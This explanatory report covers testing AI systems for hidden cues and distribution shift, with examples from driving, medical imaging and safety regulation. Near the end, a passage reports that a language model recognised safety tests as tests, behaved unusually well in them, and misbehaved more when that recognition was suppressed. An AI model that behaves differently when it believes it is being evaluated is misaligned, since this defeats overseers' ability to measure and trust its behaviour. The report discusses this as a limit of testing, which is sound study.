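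One of the weakest subgroups was small orange minivans seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. A classifier mistook 300 of 1,000 such images for snowplows, although it made no such mistake when only one of these features changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that this is because snowplows are more often orange and more often photographed in snowy forests, while a rear view hides the plough. Nobody had to suspect orange paint in advance, because colour was already on the list of features to test.

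The researchers also found 16 real photographs that fitted the description, and each classifier mistook six to eight of them for snowplows. One classifier that got six wrong had made the same error on only 1% of the generated images. The researchers picked the photographs by hand, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a good result on generated images is not enough to show that a classifier will handle real ones.

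The image generator causes some errors itself. If it draws something that isn't a minivan, the classifier may be right to label it as something else, but the search wrongly counts that as a weakness. Some features, such as the geometric layout of a scene, are also hard to request in words.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, searched real test images instead of generated ones. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label each pedestrian by age, clothing colour and other predefined attributes. A program then looked for subgroups, defined by one or two attributes, in which a detector missed unusually many pedestrians. Using real images avoids the generator's mistakes but limits the search to situations already in the collection.

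Wrong labels can make a weak subgroup look better than it is. Suppose a detector misses 50% of children and 10% of adults, but only 60% of the pedestrians whom CLIP labels as children really are children. The measured error for that label is then 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10, or 34%. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with

true error = [q × e₁ − (1 − p) × e₂] / (p + q − 1)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the measured error rates for pedestrians labelled as children and as adults, and p and q are the shares of those two labels that are correct. People estimate p and q by checking 60 images per label. In this example, if q is 0.9, e₂ is 14% and the formula recovers the true error rate of 50% for children.

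The correction assumes that the detector does no worse on images that CLIP labels wrongly. This assumption often fails, because both models make mistakes on dark or partly hidden figures. The researchers tested the method on 202,599 celebrity portraits with reliable labels. An image classifier failed to recognise a person in 69% of the portraits of women in hats. The estimate from CLIP's labels alone was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people without beards who wore hats, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true rate of 51%.

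One pedestrian detector, tested on a collection of street scenes, missed about 6% of all pedestrians but an estimated 22% of those in its weakest subgroup, which contained 14% of the pedestrians. Skin colour, clothing colour and partly hidden bodies were recurring features of the weak subgroups in this collection and in a second set of street scenes.

Before this search, the researchers removed pedestrians who looked very small in the image, because size would have dominated the results and made the labels unreliable. They therefore couldn't have found a weakness caused by small size, which may be why children were missed in the simulator. CLIP was also poor at recognising young pedestrians, with only 42% to 69% of its "young" labels correct, depending on the collection.

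### Test causes with uncontrolled data

In a simulator with traffic, a developer can't always hold everything else fixed. Pedestrians may move at random, and the log may not record how many there were. *Causal testing* replaces some of this control with knowledge about the system. The developer draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to everything it might directly affect, including variables the log omits. The diagram shows which other variables could create a misleading correlation. The developer adjusts for those, estimates the effect of interest from ordinary runs, and compares it with the effect a correct system should have.

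In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) tested four automated drivers in the CARLA simulator. Among other things, they asked whether the model of car affected how well each system drove. They ran the same routes with a Lincoln saloon and a much smaller BMW Isetta. A run with no infractions scored 1, with lower scores for worse infractions, such as 0.7 for running a red light and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A good driver should score about the same in both cars.

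Two of the drivers, neural networks trained only in the Lincoln, each scored about 0.11 lower in the BMW. If extra infractions caused the whole difference, that would be between 22 and 37 more per 100 runs, depending on their type. The result held when the researchers used only half of the data, chosen so that the two cars never drove the same route. An internal test would miss this deployment shift because it would also use the Lincoln. The networks may have relied on the view from the Lincoln or on how it handles, and the study does not distinguish the two.

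The other two drivers received exact information about the road and the traffic. One did equally well in both cars, and the other did very slightly better in the BMW. The researchers traced this difference to the test routes, some of which started the car in a position that already counted as an infraction, such as just in front of a red light. This happened less often with the BMW because it was smaller.

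For variables missing from the log, Foster and colleagues used an *instrumental variable*, a variable Z that affects the outcome Y only through the suspected cause X and has no connection with the hidden variables. If all the relationships are linear,

effect of X on Y = (effect of Z on Y) / (effect of Z on X)

The aim was to measure how much real computing time (Y) each second of simulated time (X) took in two versions of CARLA. Traffic affects both X and Y, but the log did not record the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. Route length (Z) was a suitable instrumental variable. If an extra kilometre adds 100 simulated seconds and 450 real ones, each simulated second takes 4.5 real seconds.

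For one driver, the estimate rose from 4.5 in the older version to 6.8 in the newer one. The researchers then obtained the missing traffic numbers to check their method. Compared with estimates that used those numbers, the instrumental variable estimates had a median error of 0.31, while estimates that ignored traffic had a median error of 0.001. For one of the four drivers, the instrumental variable also led to a different conclusion about whether the newer version was slower.

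The experiment was not a demanding test of the method. Two of the drivers always had 120 other vehicles and at most one pedestrian around them, so traffic varied little and there was almost nothing to correct. An instrumental variable is more useful when hidden variables have a strong effect, but a developer has no direct way of knowing whether they do.

Causal testing needs a correct causal diagram and data that include the situations of interest. If the diagram omits a variable that affects both the cause and the outcome, the estimate can be wrong even when its confidence interval is narrow.

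### A lane detector that follows the road edge

Suppose a lane detector has learned to find the right-hand lane line from a pale strip of concrete at the edge of the road. The strip runs beside the painted line on 97% of the roads in the training data. The detector is right on 99% of images with the strip and 60% of those without it, so on an internal test it scores

0.97 × 99 + 0.03 × 60 = 97.8%

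If its makers hold out a city where only 30% of roads have the strip, the score falls to 0.30 × 99 + 0.70 × 60, or 71.7%. They learn that something is wrong even if they never thought about the road edge. But if every city in their data builds roads the same way, the score stays at about 97.8% however many cities they hold out.

Counting by subgroup works immediately if someone has recorded which images show the painted line. Counting by other conditions, such as lighting, could mislead the makers. The line reflects headlights back to the camera and plain concrete does not, so the detector may behave differently at night, and the makers may wrongly conclude that it has a problem with darkness.

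The most direct test is to darken the strip in a simulator while leaving the line unchanged. If the detected line moves, the detector was using the strip. This test gives a firmer answer than any of the other methods, but testers must already suspect the strip to think of running it.

| Method | Can it reveal the problem? | Must someone have thought of the edge? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out a city | Yes, if its road edges differ | No |
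| Count by subgroup | Yes, if the records include the edge | Usually |
| Change one feature | Yes | Yes |
| Vary the encoding | Yes, if the training data have labels for the edge | Yes |
| Search combinations | Yes, if the list includes the edge or something that goes with it | Partly |
| Causal testing | Yes, for example as an unexplained effect of the city | No, if the diagram is otherwise right |

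A combination search may succeed by luck. If the list includes "country road" and "city street", and most country roads lack the strip, the search will identify country roads as a weak subgroup. The makers would then know where the detector fails, but they might collect more pictures of country roads without checking their edges for the strip.

Causal testing can work as it did for the BMW. The makers could test whether the city affects the error rate after adjusting for light, weather and traffic. If it does, they would need to look for the cause, and darkening the strip could then confirm it.

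### Removing a cue after finding it

Once developers know where a model fails, the simplest remedy is to train it on more such cases. Bennaceur and colleagues trained their pedestrian detector on 1,000 labelled examples of children from CARLA. In scenarios where the car had always hit the child, it now never did in normal weather, and it braked successfully in every run in fog. Training on only 50 labelled failures made almost no difference.

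Some of the improvement may have come from the network adapting to computer graphics rather than to children, because it had learned from photographs and the new examples came from the simulator used for the tests. Training another copy on 1,000 simulated adults would have shown how much of the improvement came from the graphics.

The researchers also tried to work around the weakness by making the car brake gently when the network was 30% confident and fully above 85%. The car had hit children in every run, and with this change it hit them in 2 of 25. The researchers don't report how often this version braked unnecessarily. A larger network was more accurate on average, but the car still braked too late at short distances. They attribute this to the network taking 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time, so something else was probably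 responsible.

Hospitals often can't collect another 1,000 rare cases. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under this constraint. In most of their experiments, they trained a network on 800 images, with eight in each subgroup where the cue was wrong.

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each subgroup.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to subgroups with larger errors.
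- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue and removes differences along it.
- RR-ClArC keeps that direction but penalises the network for responding to it.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters images until the network changes its answer. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then judges whether the true answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

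The table shows accuracy averaged over the four subgroups, where guessing would score 50%. In the "weaker cue" column, the hospital predicted the answer less reliably. The follicle images come from ovaries, and the network had to judge a follicle's stage of growth without relying on its size. The "smiles" column uses portraits with a watermark that was usually more opaque for one answer than for the other.

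| Correction | Tissue, strong cue | Tissue, weaker cue | Follicles | Smiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| DFR | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 57.5% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 56.3% |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% | 65.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 68.7% |
| CFKD | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% | 79.6% |

Most corrections helped, but none was best in every experiment. CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine. On the tissue images with the weaker cue, it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy in the worst subgroup from 42.1% to 36.2%.

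The comparison favours CFKD in some ways. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data that the other methods never received, and Bender had helped to develop CFKD. DFR normally uses fresh images, but here it had to reuse images that the network had usually already learned to classify perfectly, so it had little left to correct. A developer with a reliable expert and plenty of time might still do well with CFKD, because it is the only one of the five methods that needs no subgroup labels.

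Choosing the settings was as hard as correcting the network. For most datasets, the validation set had two images in each rare subgroup, so a setting could score very well by getting both right by chance. Delzer and Bender also tried automatic subgroup labels instead of the true ones, but these were usable in only five of the nine experiments. With these labels, RR-ClArC lowered the follicle score from 72.5% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction.

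Li and colleagues take a different approach that requires neither subgroup labels nor a known cue. An ordinary classifier learns P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the image, and can stop improving once a cue predicts the answer well enough. A *generative classifier* learns P(x | y), how probable the whole image is for each possible answer, and therefore has to account for the core feature as well as the cue. It then chooses the answer with the largest

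P(x | y) × P(y)

For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, as classifiers. The classifier adds noise to an image, tries to remove it assuming each possible label in turn, and picks the label that let it remove the noise most accurately.

The table gives accuracy in the worst subgroup or, for tissue, at the new hospital. The middle column shows the best of three other methods designed to reduce reliance on cues.

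| Task | Ordinary classifier | Best other method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue at a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier came first on every task, but its lead ranged from 46.5 percentage points for birds to half a point for hair colour. On the online comments, it did better on the worst subgroup, but accuracy on familiar data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. An accuracy of 35.8% on satellite images is still poor.

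Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch. Developers often start from a network already trained on a large dataset, so the differences could be smaller in practice. The method is also slow for images, because it processes each one several times for every possible answer. The delay may be acceptable for a tissue slide but is a serious drawback in a moving car.

### Can people list the conditions that matter?

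Most of these tests and corrections depend on a list of conditions that somebody wrote, and researchers disagree about how far to trust such a list. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue for using one. Engineers who learn that a detector misses people in dark clothing know what data to collect next, and safety standards increasingly call for evidence about named conditions in the operational design domain.

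Listing the combinations of features to test also helps a search reach rare cases. Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 pictures from the description "a car" and sorted them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type. The rarest combination made up less than 0.01% of the pictures. When they named each combination in the description, each made up at least 0.5%.

Searches without a list group images by their similarity inside a neural network and look for groups with many errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues tried three such searches on the celebrity portraits. The top group from each search had an error rate between 43% and 92%, but people struggled to say what its images had in common. One search put 64% of the classifier's errors into a single group, which gives an engineer little idea of what to fix.

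The groups also overlapped little with the weak subgroups that the reliable labels revealed. This part of the comparison is less fair because the labels cover only listed attributes, so a search would score badly for finding a real weakness outside the list. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that such searches could find weaknesses that their own can't.

Delzer and Bender found possible hidden cues using SpRAy, a method that calculates which parts of each image influenced a network's answer and groups images with similar patterns. It picked out a black bar that happened to appear only with healthy tissue in some tissue images, and the background colour in portraits. These were distractions for Delzer and Bender, who were looking for other cues, but a developer preparing a release would want to investigate both.

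With SpRAy, however, clustering programs almost never separated the groups correctly, so the researchers had to study plots and draw the boundaries by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have got the same results. OODSelect, the search used on chest X-rays, is also hard to use before release, because it needs the correct answers for data from the new setting.

Automatic search is probably best used to suggest additions to a list of test conditions. Bennaceur and colleagues extend their grammar in this way whenever a failure exposes a missing condition. A person still has to recognise what the failures have in common, which is possible when the cue is a black bar but not when it is a pattern nobody can see. For invisible cues, the list can at least include their sources, such as the hospital, scanner or city, and developers can hold out each source in turn.

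## How much testing is enough, and what to watch in use

Suppose a developer has held out every hospital in turn, searched all the listed conditions and found no failures. How much this proves depends on how many cases the tests contained and how closely they resemble the cases the system will handle in use.

### The rule of three

Let p be the system's true failure rate and n the number of independent test cases. The chance that all n cases go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

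(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n cases without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,500 cases the bound is 1 in 500. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. A developer who wants to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 and sees one failure in the first 3,000 cases needs about 4,700 cases in all, with no further failures.

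Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works within age and sex groups. In RALES, 822 patients received spironolactone. A side effect that none of them had could still affect up to 3 in 822 similar patients, or about 1 in 274.

The cases have to be independent. If 300 patients contribute ten X-rays each, and a model tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the 3,000 images provide little more evidence than 300 independent cases. The bound is then about 1% rather than 0.1%.

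### Rare subgroups

To bound the failure rate in a subgroup at 1 in 1,000, a developer needs 3,000 cases from that subgroup with no failures. If the subgroup makes up 1% of all cases, a random sample has to contain about 300,000 cases to include that many.

| Random cases, no failures | Bound for all cases | Cases from the 1% subgroup | Bound for the subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 10% |
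| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that passes 3,000 random cases could still fail on nearly one in ten people in the subgroup.

Collecting 3,000 cases from the subgroup directly takes a hundredth of the effort, but the developer has to know that the subgroup matters. The large random sample has an advantage here. If a subgroup has share s and failure rate r, it contributes s × r to the overall failure rate, so r can't exceed the overall rate divided by s. With no failures in n random cases,

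r < 3/(n × s)

This holds for every subgroup with at least that share, including those nobody has named. A clean sample of 300,000 would therefore also limit the harm from a hidden cue that misleads the system in 1% of cases, provided the sample has the same mix of cases as real use and someone knows the right answer to each.

### 275 million miles

Deaths in traffic are so rare that no developer can collect enough cases before release. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out the distance for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. People driving in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its makers would have to drive it without a single death for

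ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, those miles could rule out only a death rate more than about 200 times the human one.

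The 275 million miles must also be free of deaths. With one death, the distance needed grows to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require the makers to observe 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles of driving can provide useful evidence about the injury rate. But the injury rate is an imperfect substitute for the death rate. A car that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally steers into a barrier at 70 mph could have a low injury rate and a high death rate.

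Testing for particular conditions takes even more driving. Showing that the death rate on wet nights with worn road markings is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles in those conditions. If they make up 1% of driving, that requires 27.5 billion miles of ordinary driving.

### When the bound stops applying

The rule of three bounds the failure rate for the mix of situations in the test. Suppose the system fails at the same rate in each kind of situation as before, but the mix changes, and no situation is more than w times as common in use as it was in the test. The overall failure rate can then be at most w times higher, and the bound becomes

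3w/n

In the imaginary drug trial, people over 75 made up 10% of the participants but 60% of the patients treated later, so w is 60/10 = 6. If none of the 500 people who took the drug had a certain side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 0.6% for people like the participants and 3.6% for the later patients. If the trial had excluded people over 75, w would be infinite and there would be no bound.

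Even this formula fails if the link between input and answer changes, because the failure rate in each situation then differs from the rate in the test. A software update also changes these rates. The Tesla that crashed in Mountain View had received new software 11 days earlier, and miles driven with the old version were at best indirect evidence about the new one. Over the 12.5 years that Kalra and Paddock's fleet would need, a carmaker would replace its software many times.

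Since testing can't cover everything, developers also have to limit the harm from what the tests missed.

### Restrict where the system works

A developer can confine the system to its operational design domain. This removes the situations where w, as used above, is infinite, and the developer can then concentrate the tests on the conditions that remain.

A restriction that appears only in the instructions is easy to ignore. After RALES, doctors wrote almost a third of prescriptions for the drug for patients who did not meet the trial's published entry criteria. A car can enforce a limit itself, but only if it detects that the limit has been reached. In the lane-keeping recordings that Yang and colleagues published in 2026, the dashboard status indicated a problem in fewer than half of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive.

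A developer also cannot exclude a condition that nobody suspects, such as reflective strips on a pedestrian's clothes. In the IIHS tests, two cars failed to brake for a pedestrian wearing them.

### Run it silently first

In a silent trial, the system receives live cases from the place where it will be used and logs its answers, but nobody sees or acts on them. This tests the system with real patients and equipment without its errors harming anyone.

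The rule of three still applies to a silent trial. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day collects 3,000 cases in a month. If one patient in 100 belongs to a vulnerable subgroup, collecting 3,000 cases from that subgroup takes more than eight years. A silent trial is therefore a good way to find common problems, such as a scanner that was not represented in the model's training data, but a poor way to set an upper limit on the rate of rare ones.

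Somebody also has to decide which answers were wrong. When Yang and colleagues compared the dashboard status with a second program's view of the road, a mismatch alone didn't show which was right. In a hospital, the usual reference is the doctor's diagnosis, so an error that the doctor and the model both make goes unnoticed.

The larger weakness of silent testing is that the system's outputs don't affect what happens. In a car, a wrong turn of the wheel would alter every later camera image, but the log contains only the images that followed from the human driver's steering. When test drivers take over just before a failure, the log also lacks what the car would have done next. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers then try to reconstruct it, and the findings depend on how accurate the reconstruction is. A silent trial in a hospital can't show whether doctors would have trusted the model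 too much.

### Release it in stages

A staged release limits how many people a missed failure can reach. Suppose a system seriously harms one user in 1,000. If 100,000 people receive it at once, it harms about 100 of them before anyone has measured the rate of harm. A first stage of 1,000 people would harm about one, but there is a 37% chance that it would harm nobody and the developer would move to the next stage. With 3,000 people in the first stage, that chance falls to 5%.

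The first users also have to resemble the later ones, because otherwise there is a deployment shift between one stage and the next. Hospitals that volunteer for a first stage may have newer scanners and more staff to check the results, and a car released in June is not driven in snow until after the developer has expanded the release.

Staged deployment works only if the developer hears about failures. In April 2026, the NTSB was still asking for cars with partial automation to notify their makers of serious crashes. Failures that don't cause a crash are harder to count, because a driver who corrects a small swerve has little reason to report it.

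Each time an AI system is updated, its developers must decide again how much testing is enough. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes one approach for medical devices, in which a manufacturer specifies in advance which changes it intends to make to its AI and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The safety of each new version then depends on the tests in the plan, which may miss the same faults as the original tests.

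### Detect unfamiliar input

A system can also carry a monitor that compares each new input with the training data. If the input differs too much, the system hands over to a person, slows down or takes some other safe action. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* argues for this approach on the grounds that no training set can cover every situation and people can't supervise every system all the time. A system that asks for help when it is unsure would need supervision only then.

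The evidence that monitors can do this is mixed. Plaut describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent jumped over it and ran to the right-hand wall. It was skilfully following a spurious cue, the coin's position during training.

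The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor, which played the rest of the level. They compared several rules for when to do so:

- ask at random at the start of a level
- ask with a fixed probability at every step, so that long levels are more likely to trigger a request
- ask when the agent's most probable action falls below a set probability
- ask when several separately trained copies disagree (an ensemble)
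- ask when the input lies outside a boundary drawn around the training data (a method called SVDD)

In results published in 2026, the last two rules did no better than asking at random, although both are established ways of detecting unfamiliar data. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than researchers usually design such methods to detect. The second and third rules did best, with moderate success. The second worked partly because running to the wall does no harm in this game. An agent that did damage while pursuing the wrong goal might do it before it asked.

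False alarms limit how much a better monitor could help. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones. It would raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 inputs, and only about one would be real. People may therefore come to ignore the alarms, as drivers may ignore the dashboard status.

Handing over also takes time. The Tesla in Mountain View hit the barrier 5.9 seconds after it began to steer left, and a driver who is looking at a phone needs part of that time to understand the situation. Plaut therefore recommends that a system act cautiously until help arrives. Slowing down is usually reasonable for a car, but a hospital monitor may have no equally safe default, because leaving a patient without a diagnosis can also do harm.

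### Familiar input with a new meaning

A monitor that checks only a model's inputs cannot detect some shifts. If the input distribution P(x) stays the same while P(y | x) changes, the monitor raises alarms at its usual rate. The earlier example of two patients with identical records, only one of whom benefits from the drug, illustrates this. If a model had no genetic data, its inputs would have looked normal for the clopidogrel patients who carried a CYP2C19 variant.

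Driving has a milder version of this problem. The two edges of the gore in Mountain View may have looked like the edges of a normal lane. If so, a monitor trained on lanes would have classified the scene as normal when a warning was most needed.

To detect a change of meaning, someone has to compare the system's answers with what actually happened. If a model's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a one-sided test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 150 cases with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the rise affects only a subgroup that makes up 1% of patients, collecting 150 cases from that subgroup takes about 15,000 patients. Outcomes also arrive late, since a pathologist may take days to confirm a cancer and the outcome of a heart drug can take years.

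Monitoring inputs can give warning before any harm occurs, but it misses changes in what those inputs mean. Monitoring outcomes can find those changes, but only after some people have received wrong answers.

### Warning signs during training

It would be better to know before release that a model is about to become dependent on a cue. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tested whether the training process itself gives a warning. ("OOD" again stands for out-of-distribution.)

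Monin trained small networks to classify handwritten digits as low or high. Each training image had a coloured pixel in the corner that always matched the right answer. In many runs, accuracy on images without the pixel stayed close to accuracy on the training distribution for a while, then fell below it. Monin counted a run as degraded once the gap exceeded 5 percentage points and stayed above that level for most of the next 90 steps.

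A simple statistical model then predicted whether this would happen within the next 200 training steps. Its inputs were nine quantities from the previous 100 steps, including the training loss, the size of the weights and the network's confidence, but no results from images without the pixel.

| What the predictor received | Accuracy, same network design | Accuracy, different design |
|---|---|---|
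| Number of training steps only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All nine quantities | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Confidence and entropy only | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Weights and gradients only | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Guessing would score 0.50. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the possible answers, and gradients are the corrections that training makes to the weights. Confidence, entropy and gradients all helped on networks of the same design, but only confidence and entropy also helped on the other design.

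The recent history mattered more than the current state. On runs that never degraded, a predictor that used only the latest values gave false warnings at least 75% of the time. Adding the average, spread and trend of the last 100 steps reduced this to about 3%.

This is a proof of principle on tiny networks with one perfectly reliable, artificial cue. Monin also left out runs that degraded too early to provide enough data. The predictor had to learn from runs whose degradation was already known, and Monin could identify those only by testing on images without the pixel. A developer who doesn't know the cue has no such images. The method would become useful if a predictor trained on known cues could recognise dependence on unknown ones, which nobody has shown.

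### Language models that recognise a test

With large language models, the test can become a cue. If a model behaves well whenever a conversation looks like an evaluation, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in other conversations. Plaut therefore treats the change from supervised to unsupervised work as a distribution shift.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that the model recognised many of the test scenarios as tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so. When the researchers suppressed internal signals linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This is stronger evidence that recognising a test affects the model's behaviour than its remarks about being tested, because the researchers changed the suspected cue. More tests of the same kind would not help,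 since a thousand tests without a failure would put an upper limit on the failure rate only for conversations that the model takes for tests.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for test data, but most don't apply yet. On 24 July 2026 the European Union published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment decisions, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A type of system already on the market by its deadline can stay there under the old conditions until its maker changes the design significantly.

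*Article 10*, on the European Commission's website, requires test data to be "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. The data must also take account of the geographical and practical setting, as far as the system's purpose requires. The article doesn't mention an external test, so a developer could comply by testing on data held back from the training hospitals, if those hospitals resembled the ones where the system will be used.

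Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases that could affect health and safety. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include accuracy for specific groups of people. The Act will therefore require some subgroup results, but it sets no minimum number of cases. Testing 30 cases with no failures would still leave a failure rate of up to 10% possible. The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect bias. The Omnibus extended that permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

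*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to remain accurate and robust throughout its life. Developers will also need a plan for monitoring the system once it is on the market, and the Commission must publish guidance on that plan by 2 September 2027.

The Act's list of product laws, *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes medical devices in Section A, so these duties should apply to a model that reads X-rays. The duties may be reduced, because the Commission can limit them where device law already gives equal protection. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, also describes a December 2025 proposal that would make the device rules the main framework.

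Section B covers the laws on vehicle approval. Under *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and these do not include Articles 10 and 15. A lane-keeping system will face similar duties only if the EU adds them to its vehicle rules.

In the United States, the FDA reviews medical devices before sale, but its guidance on AI consists of recommendations. The most relevant document covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. It was first published as a draft in January 2025 and seems not to be final yet. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, it encourages developers to validate performance across representative populations and to watch for drift after release. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance, which ranks below the A-list, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize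 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI guidance was a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. For devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) was still at the discussion-paper stage in August, when it asked for comments on testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

Carmakers can use two international standards. ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system can't handle a situation, such as a low sun or worn lines. Under it, developers must look for conditions that trigger such failures, test the known ones, and provide evidence that the remaining unknown ones pose an acceptably small risk. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers the machine-learning parts of a vehicle, including the data used to train and test them. Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

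| Rule | Status in December 2026 | External test? | Subgroup results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 | Not by name | Yes, but with no minimum number of cases |
| EU AI Act, cars | Main duties don't apply directly | No | No |
| FDA guidance on the life of AI devices | Apparently still a draft | Not binding | Encouraged, not binding |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary | No set test | By driving condition, chosen by the developer |
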